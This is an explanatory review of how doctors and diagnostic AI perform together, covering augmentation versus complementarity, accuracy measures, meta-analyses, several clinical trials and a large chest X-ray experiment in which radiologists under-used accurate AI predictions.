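# Combining doctors' judgement with AI predictions in diagnosis: how presentation and effort shape the gain

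## What does it mean for a doctor and an AI to do better together?

Medical diagnosis means deciding which disease, if any, explains a patient's symptoms, scans and test results. Programs based on artificial intelligence (AI) now do parts of this work, such as estimating from a chest X-ray how likely pneumonia is. Both doctors and these programs make mistakes. US regulators have mostly approved the programs as support for a doctor, and few operate autonomously (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*). The AI therefore usually acts as an advisor, and the doctor makes the final decision.

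Pairing a doctor with an AI could help if they make different mistakes, because each can then catch some of the other's. Augmentation means that the doctor is more accurate with the AI than without it. Complementarity is harder to achieve, because the pair must be more accurate than either the doctor or the AI alone. Suppose that a doctor alone gets 70% of cases right, an AI alone gets 80%, and the doctor with the AI's advice gets 76%. This is augmentation, because the doctor has gained six points, but it is not complementarity, because the pair is four points below the AI alone.

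Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, make the same distinction, calling the two outcomes "human augmentation" and "human–AI synergy". They illustrate it with two experiments from outside medicine. Both used the same interface and an AI that was 73% accurate. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which is augmentation only because the AI scored higher alone. When identifying birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, which is complementarity because the combination beat both people and the AI alone.

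Augmentation, meaning that a doctor does better with the AI than alone, is easy to achieve when the AI is more accurate than the doctor. Steyvers and Kumar (2024), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, observe that a person could achieve it by always accepting the AI's advice, which raises the question of why the person is involved. Augmentation still matters wherever law or ethics requires a doctor to decide, because the realistic alternative is the same doctor without help.

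### Where a gain can come from

When a doctor and an AI agree, the final diagnosis will almost always be the one they share, so the cases that matter are the ones where they disagree. Their two accuracy figures are not enough to work out how many of those cases there are. Both columns below describe a doctor who is right in 70 cases out of 100 and an AI that is right in 80.

| Of 100 patients | Errors unrelated | Errors mostly shared |
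|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56 | 68 |
| Only the doctor right | 14 | 2 |
| Only the AI right | 24 | 12 |
| Both wrong | 6 | 18 |
| Most the pair could get right by choosing between the two answers | 94 | 82 |

A doctor who always knew which answer to trust would reach 94 if the doctor's and the AI's errors were unrelated, but would get only two more patients right than the AI alone if the errors were shared. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reaches the same conclusion by formal analysis, and found in tests on real-world forecasting problems that current models do not naturally have the error pattern needed for complementarity.

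Room for a gain does not guarantee one. In the first column there are 38 disagreements, and a doctor who sided with the AI in all of them would get 24 right. The doctor who ends up at 76% got only 20 right. Perhaps this doctor accepted the AI's advice in 15 of the 24 cases where it was right and in 9 of the 14 where it was wrong. Compared with working alone, the doctor gained 15 correct diagnoses and lost 9. Compared with the AI alone, the pair gained 5 correct diagnoses because the doctor rejected wrong advice, and lost 9 because the doctor rejected correct advice.

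More generally, when the final decision keeps every diagnosis on which the doctor and the AI agree, the definitions in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) imply two conditions. The pair beats the AI only if the doctor's correct overrides outnumber the wrong ones, and it beats the doctor only if the advice corrects more errors than it introduces. Following the AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong is called appropriate reliance, and complementarity depends on having enough of it.

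A doctor and an AI can err on different patients for two reasons, according to Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025) in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*. The first is a difference in capability, meaning that they process the same evidence differently. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritizing human-AI collaboration in healthcare*, give the example of AI identifying a heart-rhythm disorder from electrocardiograms that look normal to the human eye. The second is a difference in information. Doctors often have contextual information, meaning facts about the patient that the AI lacks. Agarwal and colleagues give the case of a cloudy patch on a chest X-ray, which could be fluid, pus or blood. A persistent cough in the patient's history suggests pneumonia, and its absence makes cancer more likely. The AI can't learn about the cough from the image, however well it reads it. Someone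 would have to give it the patient's history, which privacy law and the labour of preparing records make difficult.

### Measuring accuracy

"Percent correct" is a crude measure. If one patient in ten has a disease, a program that calls everybody healthy is 90% correct but misses every patient who has it. Researchers therefore report sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the doctor or program flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the doctor or program clears.

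Many programs produce a probability, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which doctors act. A lower threshold raises sensitivity but lowers specificity. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Experts often recommend extensive surgery when that probability is above 10%. This threshold means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each necessary one, on the view that missing a cancer is nine times worse than an unnecessary extensive operation.

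The area under the ROC curve (AUC) summarises performance over all thresholds. The ROC curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate, and the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. ADNEX reached 0.91 in a test on 894 women.

AUC depends only on how a program ranks patients. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, even though a woman at extreme risk would then fall below the threshold for surgery. The division would ruin calibration, the match between the stated probabilities and how often patients have the disease. When a well-calibrated program gives patients a 30% probability of disease, about 30 in 100 of them have it. A doctor who weighs the program's number against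 a personal impression needs good calibration at least as much as a good AUC.

### Deciding what the right answer was

All these measures compare diagnoses with an accepted answer, such as a biopsy result. Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti (2024), in *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, recommend calling this answer the "reference standard" rather than the popular "ground truth", which suggests a certainty that medicine often lacks.

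Most conditions have no error-free test, according to Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013), in *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*. An enlarged heart, for example, shows up only on imaging, in surgery or at autopsy. Where a definitive test exists, doctors tend to order it for patients they already suspect have the condition, so a study that scored only the tested patients would leave out many of the cases doctors missed. Researchers commonly use a panel of experts instead. Agarwal and colleagues had five experienced chest radiologists examine each patient's X-ray and clinical history and state a probability for each finding. A finding counted as present if their average probability exceeded 50%.

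A panel is a reasonable standard, since most patients would do better with the pooled view of five specialists than with one doctor's opinion. But "accuracy" then means agreement with the panel. If the doctor and the panel make the same mistake, the doctor's answer counts as correct, and an AI that detects something no radiologist can see is marked wrong. Panels also vary in quality. Among the 81 studies that Bertens and colleagues reviewed, the most common panel had two members, and 83% of the studies left out key information about the method. Only 53 reported whether the panel knew the result of the test under evaluation or other tests, and 23 of those withheld the evaluated test's result. This matters for AI because experts who have seen the program's output may be swayed by it, which would inflate its measured accuracy.

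### How two pieces of evidence combine

When a doctor and an AI both find signs of disease in the same patient, the easiest way to calculate how sure the doctor should now be is to use odds. A base rate of 10% means one patient with the disease for every nine without it, or odds of 1 to 9. The strength of a finding is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often it occurs in patients with the disease than in patients without it. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives the new odds.

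In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 have the disease, so the odds of disease are 1 to 9. The doctor sees a suspicious shadow in 80 of those 100 patients and in 180 of the other 900. These rates, 80% and 20%, give a likelihood ratio of 4. For patients with a shadow, the odds of disease are therefore 4 to 9, and the probability is 80 in 260, or about 31%. The AI raises an alert in 60% of patients with the disease and 10% of those without it, a likelihood ratio of 6. If its evidence is independent of the doctor's, it raises an alert for 48 of the 80 patients and 18 of the 180. For patients with both a shadow and an alert, the odds of disease are 24 to 9, and the probability is 48 in 66, or about 73%.

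"Independent" here means that, among patients with the disease, the alert is equally likely whether or not the doctor has seen the shadow, and that the same is true among patients without the disease. Two readings of the same X-ray will seldom meet this condition. In the extreme case, an AI would only repeat what the doctor saw, giving an alert for exactly the 260 patients who have the shadow. The alert would add no information about those patients, so their probability of disease should stay at 31%. Tested alone, this AI would still have a likelihood ratio of 4, and a doctor who multiplied it in would wrongly arrive at 64%. Agarwal and colleagues call this mistake signal dependence neglect, and it is one of several ways people misweigh such evidence.

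Most real pairs fall somewhere in between. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that when two tests are positively dependent, the second test's sensitivity is higher among patients who tested positive on the first and lower among those who tested negative. A doctor therefore needs the AI's likelihood ratio among patients in whom the doctor has already found something, which cannot be calculated from the AI's overall sensitivity and specificity alone.

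An AI that gives a probability has already included the base rate. If it gives 40% for a patient from this population, it has multiplied the odds by six, from 1:9 to 2:3. The doctor's estimate is 31%. If the doctor and the AI rely on independent evidence and both estimates are well calibrated, the combined probability should be 73%, well above either. Averaging the two, which feels natural, gives about 36%.

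### Two kinds of AI

This arithmetic suits image classifiers, programs that turn a picture into probabilities. CheXpert, the one that Agarwal and colleagues used, takes only a chest X-ray as input and outputs a list of probabilities. It was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays of 65,240 patients, with labels for fourteen findings.

Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, produce text, for example a list of possible diagnoses with a paragraph of reasoning. This output has no threshold to adjust, so a study may instead score whether the list includes the right diagnosis. A language model can write "70%", but researchers have to check the calibration of that figure like any other. It can also process a typed case history, which reduces the doctor's advantage in contextual information. But if the doctor wrote the history, the doctor's judgement has already shaped the model's evidence, so the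 two opinions are less independent than they look. The two kinds of AI are also becoming less distinct. Li and colleagues describe assistants that handle both images and language and discuss cases with pathologists.

### What each kind of study can show

The cheapest design is the vignette experiment, in which doctors diagnose patients from written descriptions. Researchers control both the descriptions and the AI's advice, so they can include wrong recommendations and count how many doctors accept them. But someone has already chosen which facts to include, the doctors can't examine a patient, and their mistakes can't harm anyone.

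In a reader study, doctors interpret scans from past patients with and without AI, and the AI can process the same scans alone. The study can therefore measure how well the doctors perform alone, how well the AI performs alone, and how well the doctors perform with AI, which are the three results needed to test for complementarity. It cannot show what happens to patients afterwards. In one part of the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists read the same patients' scans in four sessions, with different information each time. The sessions were at least two weeks apart so that memory would not carry over.

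Experiments of both kinds tend to be short. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reviewed 74 studies of people working with AI, in medicine and elsewhere. The typical study had a single session, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right, and the median number of cases was 30. Such results describe people who have just started using an AI, and a doctor who has used one for a year may behave differently.

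A randomised trial in care assigns patients, or groups of patients, by chance to diagnosis with or without AI or another digital aid. The German DASI trial, which *Taking a closer look* reports, tested an app that takes patients' histories in urgent care. Three general practitioners, who did not know which group each patient was in, formed a committee and made their own diagnoses from case files that left out the treating doctors' conclusions. The researchers measured accuracy by how often the treating doctors agreed with the committee. Trials like this include the time pressure and untidy cases that experiments leave out, but Li and colleagues complain that robust multi-hospital trials are scarce. A trial that compares doctors with and without AI can establish augmentation, but it can establish complementarity only if researchers also score the AI alone on the same patients.

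## How often does the pair beat both the doctor and the AI?

Vaccaro and colleagues searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, in medicine and elsewhere, that scored people alone, the AI alone and the two together. They found 5,126 papers, of which 74 qualified. Those papers reported 106 experiments, which gave 370 measurements of how much the combination gained or lost.

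### The average result

The experiments scored performance in different ways, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted the results to a common scale called Hedges' g. Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores among participants, with a correction for small samples. If doctors' scores on a test typically vary by 10 points around their average, a g of 0.5 means a difference of five points. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

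The average experiment produced augmentation but not complementarity. People with AI beat people alone by 0.64, but fell short of the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). On the doctors' test, doctors with AI would score about six points higher than doctors alone, but about two points lower than the better of the doctor or the AI alone.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were more accurate alone. Where people were more accurate, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was more accurate, it beat the combination by 0.54, but the combination still beat people alone by 0.74. Judging by the last two figures, advice seems to have moved people a little more than halfway from their own level to the AI's, though this is a rough estimate because averages of g from different experiments don't add up exactly. Vaccaro and colleagues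 suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI, but they did not test this.

The type of task mattered too. Combinations did worse than the better partner by 0.27 when people chose from a fixed set of options. They did better by 0.19 when people created something open-ended, such as a text or an image, though this gain could have been chance. Most diagnostic experiments are closer to choosing from fixed options.

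These averages poorly predict the result at any particular hospital. Some experiments tested doctors, while others tested students or people doing paid online tasks, and the results varied far more than chance would explain. In over 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the averages provide little evidence about other arrangements, such as pooling separate diagnoses by a rule. The comparison is also strict because researchers identify the better partner after seeing the scores, while someone choosing between the person and the AI in advance might choose wrongly.

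Inexperience may explain part of the shortfall. Berger and colleagues reanalysed the same 74 papers and found tentative evidence of better results in experiments where participants were told which answers had been right. But those experiments may have differed in other ways, so a direct test would have to vary the feedback within one experiment.

### Does the result hold for newer AI?

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, object that most of these experiments predate the strongest language models and often used simple classifiers. The average may therefore not apply to current systems.

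A second meta-analysis, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's *AutoAnalysis* (2026), largely answers this objection. It covered only generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, and shared almost no studies with the earlier one. AI agents found and screened the studies and extracted the data, gathering 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with generative AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better partner by 0.35.

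The second figure rests on much less evidence than the first, because only 54 of the 451 experiments also measured how the AI performed alone. Excluding eight outliers among them reduced the shortfall to 0.20. The automation is another source of error, because the authors checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage. Even so, a shortfall of similar size has now appeared in two nearly separate bodies of research, with quite different kinds of AI.

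### The medical evidence

Most medical studies of doctors working with AI report positive results, but many did not test for complementarity, meaning whether the pair beats both the doctor and the AI. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) reviewed 140 studies, 88 of them on diagnosis, and classed the results of 75 of those 88 as positive. Only 67 compared clinicians with and without AI, and only 36 of those 67 also reported how the AI did alone. A "positive" result could also mean faster work or satisfied users. Strong and colleagues cite a separate analysis of 52 clinical studies, which found that AI can improve clinicians' performance but that full complementarity is uncommon.

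*Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* pools 23 studies. Clinicians' sensitivity was 0.66 without AI and 0.79 with it, and their specificity was 0.82 without AI and 0.87 with it. If these differences are real, AI helped clinicians find more cancers with fewer false alarms, but the review describes the overall improvement as not statistically significant. The review compares clinicians with and without AI, so it doesn't show whether clinicians using AI outperform AI alone.

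There is less pooled medical evidence for language models. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found ten eligible studies up to June 2025, but could pool only two for diagnostic accuracy. Clinicians with a model were 1.59 times as likely to be right as those without one, but the confidence interval ran from 0.08 to 32.74, so the result is compatible with either a large benefit or a large harm. In studies that also tested the model alone, clinicians with the model did not always beat it.

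### A success, and a common way of falling short

*Advancing Human-AI Complementarity (2022)* describes a study in which pathologists using an algorithm were more accurate than either the pathologists or the algorithm alone. The pathologists also found the images considerably easier to review with the algorithm.

More often, people reject too much good advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten data sets in which people received an AI's recommendation before deciding. Four were medical, including two from a colonoscopy experiment by Reverberi and colleagues (2022), one with expert endoscopists and one with less experienced ones. The other six covered tasks such as spotting fake videos and predicting rearrest.

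Across the ten data sets, people's own judgement conflicted with correct advice in about 21 of every 100 cases and with incorrect advice in about 13. They switched to the correct advice only 34% of the time, but kept their own correct answer 80% of the time when the advice was wrong.

These rates imply that, of the 34 disputed cases, people working alone would typically have got 13 right. With advice they got between 17 and 18 right, about seven by switching to the AI's answer and ten by keeping their own. The AI alone would have got 21. Per 100 cases, people with advice therefore got between four and five more answers right than people working alone, and between three and four fewer than the AI alone.

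The main fault here is automation neglect, or giving the AI's advice too little weight relative to one's own judgement. But the figures are averages over very different tasks, and in some data sets people with the AI's advice beat the AI alone.

### RareLens

The shortfall can be much larger when the AI performs far better than the doctors. In *RareLens*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a system for rare diseases that combines the outputs of several language models and learns how much weight to give each. They tested it on past records of 371 patients with rare diseases and 916 without. Twenty-three physicians from ten hospitals each committed to an assessment before seeing the system's output.

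The test covered successive decisions in each case: whether to suspect a rare disease at the first visit, which disease it was, how to treat it and what would happen to the patient. The table shows results for the patients who had a rare disease.

| Share of rare-disease cases | Physicians alone | Physicians with RareLens | RareLens alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged at the first visit | 36.9% | 56.9% | 78.4% |
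| Still correct after the first diagnosis | 7.0% | 32.4% | 52.3% |
| Correct at every stage | 0.8% | 10.0% | 21.3% |

The physicians improved a great deal, but at the last stage their success rate was still less than half the system's. After seeing the system's output at the first visit, they corrected 49.8% of their errors and changed only 7.3% of their correct answers to wrong ones. They fell short because they left the other half of their errors uncorrected, not because they adopted bad advice.

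The bottom row exaggerates the gap in ordinary skill, because one mistake at any stage counts as failure. Overall accuracy at the first visit, counting patients with and without rare diseases, was between 76.4% and 82.9% for all three groups. Rare diseases also make collaboration harder, because a physician may never have seen the condition the system suggests and so has little basis for judging the suggestion. Chen and colleagues suspect that physicians stayed attached to their first impression or distrusted the system, but they did not measure either.

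### From GPT-4 to later trials

In an early randomised trial by Goh and colleagues (2024), physicians diagnosed written cases with either the language model GPT-4 or conventional resources. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) write in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve the physicians' reasoning, even though the model did well by itself. A later trial gave physicians information about each patient in steps and found that GPT-4 modestly improved their decisions about care.

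Later trials have found clearer gains for physicians. *From Tool to Teammate* tested a version of GPT customised for collaboration, which combined its own view with the clinician's and added critiques. Clinicians scored 9.9 percentage points higher than with conventional resources when the AI gave its opinion first, and 6.8 points higher when it gave its opinion second. The trial changed both the tool and how it worked with clinicians, so the gain may not have come from a better model.

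Cusacovich and colleagues tested an assistant that listens to a consultation and displays possible diagnoses as it unfolds, using GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4. In April and May 2025, 13 family physicians in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, based on 40 deliberately difficult cases. Physicians could submit up to three diagnoses per consultation. After statistical adjustment, their submissions included the correct diagnosis in 62.3% of consultations without the assistant and 74.6% with it.

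This is augmentation, but the comparison was weak because the physicians without the assistant could not look anything up. At least one author also lists the assistant's maker as an affiliation.

The trial found no evidence that the pair beat both the physician alone and the AI alone. An assisted physician's odds of being right were 1.24 times those of the AI alone, but the confidence interval ran from 0.45 to 3.44, so a trial of this size could have missed a substantial advantage in either direction. The AI's result also depended on physicians, because it worked from conversations they had conducted. If a physician failed to ask about a symptom, the AI would have lacked that information too. An AI that had to interview the patient itself might have done better or worse.

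The assistant helped most on the cases that physicians found hardest. Accuracy rose by 44 points in the hardest quarter of cases and fell by 8 points in the easiest. Some of this contrast is an artefact, because the researchers ranked difficulty by how the unassisted physicians had performed. A case that those physicians got wrong by chance would be ranked as hard and would also appear to benefit from AI.

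Physicians may also have shown automation bias, which means giving the AI's advice too much weight relative to one's own judgement. When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, physicians who could see it gave a matching first diagnosis in 57% of consultations, compared with 40% for physicians who couldn't see it. The difference could have been due to chance. But even without seeing the AI's suggestion, physicians often made the same mistake, which limits the possible gain from combining the two.

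### Why a better AI makes the test harder

As an AI improves, a doctor has fewer of its errors to correct and more chances to reject correct advice. The table shows this for a doctor who is right in 70% of cases and whose errors are unrelated to the AI's. The last column assumes that the doctor overrides the AI in half of the cases where only the doctor is right.

| AI's accuracy | Only the doctor right, per 1,000 patients | Only the AI right, per 1,000 patients | Share of those correct AI answers the doctor can reject before the pair falls behind the AI |
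|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 140 | 240 | 29% |
| 90% | 70 | 270 | 13% |
| 98% | 14 | 294 | 2% |

With an AI that is 80% accurate, the doctor corrects 70 errors, so the pair beats the AI as long as the doctor rejects fewer than 70 correct answers. With an AI that is 98% accurate, the doctor corrects only seven errors, and rejecting eight correct answers out of 294 is enough to make the pair less accurate than the AI alone. Even a doctor who overrode this AI perfectly would add only 1.4 percentage points, and an experiment would need a very large number of cases to detect a gain of that size.

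Suppose that this doctor switches to correct advice 34% of the time and resists incorrect advice 80% of the time, as in the ten data sets, whatever the AI's quality. The pair then beats both partners only if the AI's accuracy falls in a narrow range, between about 58% and 74%. Below that range the advice makes the doctor less accurate, and above it the AI does better alone. This would produce the losses that Vaccaro and colleagues found where the AI is stronger, even if stronger and weaker people were equally good at judging advice.

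In seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues found a "dominance trap": when the AI is much more accurate than the people using it, they become less likely to correct its errors. The doctor then misses some of the few remaining chances to help. To avoid this, the doctor needs some sign that the AI is wrong about a particular patient, because knowing that the AI is better overall is not enough. Campagner and colleagues cite a proof that a rule based only on the partners' overall accuracy cannot, in general, guarantee that the pair will beat both the doctor and the AI.

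Contextual information can provide such a sign. If a program becomes almost perfect at reading X-rays, many of its remaining errors may involve patients whose history changes what the image means. A doctor who knows that history could correct a larger share of those errors than in the table, which is based on the assumption that the doctor's errors are unrelated to the program's.

Average accuracy may also be the wrong measure. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that including a person can be worthwhile if they prevent rare but very serious errors, even if the AI is more accurate on average. A doctor who rejected ten correct diagnoses of minor conditions but caught one cancer the AI had missed might do more good than harm, yet would lower the pair's accuracy in an experiment that counts every error equally.

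The accuracy figures in this literature go out of date quickly. The classifier in the experiment with 227 radiologists is from 2019, and much stronger language models have replaced GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The findings about people may last longer, since combinations fell short of the better partner with both older and newer kinds of AI, but they could change too. Berger and colleagues warn that people may default to an AI's suggestions when they know it is better than they are, especially under time pressure. If a doctor always did so, the pair would perform exactly as well as the AI alone and could never beat it.

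## What happened when radiologists were shown accurate predictions?

In a large experiment on chest X-rays, radiologists moved their assessments only part of the way towards the predictions of an AI that outperformed most of them, and on average they became no more accurate. Agarwal and colleagues first released the study in 2023 and revised it in August 2026.

### The experiment

The participants were 227 professional radiologists. Most worked for teleradiology companies, which interpret scans remotely for hospitals, and 33 were staff radiologists at VinMec, a Vietnamese healthcare group. About 60% had used AI tools in radiology before. They read X-rays of 324 past patients from Stanford University's healthcare system.

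The radiologists saw each X-ray alone, with the AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. This two-by-two design separates the effect of the AI from the effect of the history, and shows whether one changes the other. The history consisted of the treating doctor's note, vital signs and laboratory results. Some notes were very short, such as one that gave only an age, a sex and "chest pain", and another that was just the word "Trauma".

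Radiologists vary widely in skill, so comparing a group with AI to a group without it would have required a great many radiologists. Agarwal and colleagues instead compared each radiologist's performance across conditions, using three designs with different weaknesses.

| Design | Radiologists | What each radiologist read | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | 60 patients once each, 15 in each condition | No radiologist reads the same patient with and without AI |
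| 2 | 33 | The same 60 patients in all four conditions, over four sessions | Radiologists may remember earlier readings |
| 3 | 35 | 50 patients without AI, then the same 50 with it | A second look may change the answer by itself |

Remembering AI predictions from earlier sessions does not seem to have distorted the results of the second design. Radiologists' assessments moved closer to an AI prediction when it was on the screen, but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session.

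For each finding, radiologists set a slider to the probability that the patient had it, guided by six labelled ranges from "Highly unlikely" (below 10%) to "Highly likely" (90% or more). Unless they had ruled the finding out, they also said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up, which the treating doctor normally decides. The main results cover two broad findings, airspace opacity (cloudy areas in the lungs) and cardiomediastinal abnormality (an abnormality of the heart or the central part of the chest).

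The AI was CheXpert, the 2019 classifier that uses only the image. Before starting, the radiologists learned how it worked and how well it had performed, saw its output for 50 example patients, and had to pass a comprehension test. In a closing survey, only 16% said they thought it was inaccurate, so general distrust probably doesn't explain the results.

The panel of five chest specialists at Mount Sinai Hospital judged whether each finding was present or absent, and their verdict was the reference standard. A radiologist's error was the distance between the slider and this verdict, so a radiologist who chose 30% was 30 points off if the panel had marked the finding absent and 70 points off if present.

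### How much there was to gain

The AI had an AUC of 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. To estimate what the two could achieve together, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, a formula that weighs several inputs to predict a yes-or-no outcome. The inputs were the AI's prediction and the probability a radiologist gave after seeing the patient's history but not the AI's prediction. The combination reached an AUC of 0.88, higher than that of 86% of the radiologists. Complementarity was therefore possible, though by a modest margin. Fitting and scoring the formula on the same readings inflates its AUC, but the effect should be small because the formula has so few weights.

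How the AI compared with the radiologists also varied by finding. It beat 89% of them at detecting atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, but only 43% at detecting pneumothorax, air trapped around the lung. The 78% figure applies only to the two broad findings taken together.

Other data also suggest that radiologists can improve on an algorithm's predictions. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) compared radiologists with algorithms on a different set of chest X-rays. For three of the five findings, the radiologists did not beat the algorithms on average, but at least two radiologists did on a sizeable minority of patients. Those radiologists saw only the X-ray, so clinical history cannot explain their advantage.

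### The average result

Without the AI, the radiologists' probabilities differed from its predictions by about 21 points on average, and seeing those predictions reduced the gap by 18.3%. But the experiment found no augmentation, let alone complementarity. The radiologists' average error was 22.6 points with the X-ray alone and 0.3 points higher when the AI's predictions were added, with a standard error of 0.4. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly half a point better to one point worse, which is fairly strong evidence that any average benefit was tiny.

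Clinical history reduced the error by 0.9 points, or 4.0%. Agarwal and colleagues take this as evidence that radiologists can use contextual information that the AI lacks. They found no sign that having the history made the AI's predictions more or less useful.

*CheXthought* (2026), a newer data set, also suggests a modest benefit from clinical history that varies by disease. Radiologists read chest X-rays accurately 29.4% of the time when their written reasoning mentioned the clinical context and 24.9% when it did not. The difference was 16 points for pneumothorax but slightly negative for pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). Nobody assigned these radiologists to use the context, and they may have mentioned it more often when it was informative, so the randomised comparison is better evidence of cause.

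The result for the AI is similar when the analysis covers more than the two broad findings. *Human Experts and Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, 2022), the public registration of the second design, lists two wider pools as primary: all findings, and all findings with AI predictions. Across the three designs, the AI changed the average error by no more than 0.1 points in either pool. The benefit of history was also small in these pools. For the findings with AI predictions, it was 0.2 points against a baseline error of 8.5.

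### Help and harm that cancel out

Radiologists can move towards a more accurate AI's predictions without becoming more accurate themselves. Suppose that two patients do not have the finding. For the first, a radiologist who would have estimated a 40% chance of it sees that the AI gives 5% and moves to 30%, ten points closer to the right answer. For the second, a radiologist who would have said 5% sees that the AI gives 40% and moves to 15%, ten points further away. Their average error is unchanged.

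In the experiment, when the AI gave a probability below 20%, radiologists who saw the prediction had smaller errors than those who did not. When it gave a middling probability, those who saw it had larger errors and made more wrong decisions about treatment or follow-up. Too few cases had high AI probabilities to say much about them.

A doctor who gave every prediction its proper weight would do at least as well on average with the AI as without it, even when the AI was unsure, because they could ignore the prediction. The harm from uncertain predictions therefore suggests that radiologists made mistakes in using them. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their own probabilities on average, although a statistical model of correct updating implied they should have lowered them. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to both automation neglect and signal dependence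 neglect.

Two reanalyses of the same experiment support the view that the AI could influence radiologists in either direction. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) studied 140 of the participants and found that inaccurate predictions made them less accurate, both for all findings combined and for half of the individual findings. In *Impact of AI Assistance on Radiologist Follow-up Recommendations in Chest Radiography*, Patel found that when the AI's confidence was above its median, radiologists' odds of recommending treatment or follow-up were 1.66 times as high with the AI as with history alone. When its confidence was below the median, the odds were 0.92 times as high.

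Agarwal and colleagues also sorted cases by the radiologist's assessment without the AI. In this comparison, the AI helped when the radiologist had been unsure and did harm when the radiologist had been confident that the finding was absent. This is plausible, since the AI can only mislead a doctor who is already right, but the evidence is weaker than it appears.

Yu and colleagues warn about the problem of reversion to the mean, in which an unusually good or bad reading tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. If a radiologist, partly by luck, puts a healthy patient's chance of disease at 2%, a second estimate will probably be higher, so the error will rise. If the first estimate is 50%, the second will probably be lower and the error will fall. Because the same unaided reading was used both to sort the cases and as the baseline, chance alone could make the AI appear to harm confident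 readings and help unsure ones, even if it had no effect.

Yu and colleagues found that this illusion can be large. Radiologists with larger unaided errors seemed to benefit much more from the AI when error and benefit were measured on the same patients, but the relationship was no longer statistically significant when they were measured on different patients. Agarwal and colleagues report no comparable check on their sorting by unaided readings. Their second design would allow one, because each radiologist read every patient twice without AI, once with the history and once without. Sorting by the AI's prediction avoids the problem, because the prediction does not depend on how a radiologist happened to read the image.

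### Does the reference standard decide the result?

An expert panel can be wrong, so Agarwal and colleagues repeated the analysis with other reference standards. For some, they combined the Mount Sinai panel's opinions differently, and for others they replaced the panel with the average unaided opinion of every participant except the radiologist being scored.

The table shows how much error changed, in percentage points, when radiologists received the AI's predictions or the history as well as the X-ray. Negative numbers mean less error. Standard errors are in brackets, and an effect smaller than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.

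| Reference standard | Share of radiologists the AI beat | Change with AI | Change with history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel average above 50% (main analysis) | 78% | +0.3 (0.4) | −0.9 (0.4) |
| Panel average above 30% | 78% | −0.1 (0.4) | −1.1 (0.4) |
| Panel's average probability, with no cut-off | Not reported | −0.6 (0.3) | −0.7 (0.3) |
| Only cases where the panel average was clearly above or below 50% | 61% | +0.7 (0.4) | −0.4 (0.4) |
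| Other participants, with X-ray and history | 43% | +0.8 (0.4) | −1.4 (0.4) |
| Other participants, with X-ray only | 48% | +1.9 (0.4) | +0.3 (0.4) |

AI gives no sizeable benefit under any of the standards. The most favourable standard shows an improvement of 0.6 points on a baseline of 18.3, and the least favourable shows clear harm. Agarwal and colleagues report that the contrast between confident and uncertain AI predictions also holds under the alternative standards.

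The AI was not clearly more accurate than the radiologists. When judged against the other participants' opinions, it beat fewer than half of them, which makes their failure to improve less surprising. Even by that measure, statistically combining the radiologist's and the AI's assessments beat 63% to 65% of the radiologists, so they could still have gained from the AI's predictions.

The participants' opinions are probably a biased standard. If most radiologists misread a certain kind of shadow, their average opinion will contain the same mistake, and a radiologist whom the AI corrects will seem to have got worse. This bias should be greatest in the last row, where the standard reflects only what unaided radiologists see in the image. It could explain why AI seemed to do harm and why the patient's history seemed not to help. The Mount Sinai panel is a more defensible standard, but five specialists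 from one hospital may also share habits.

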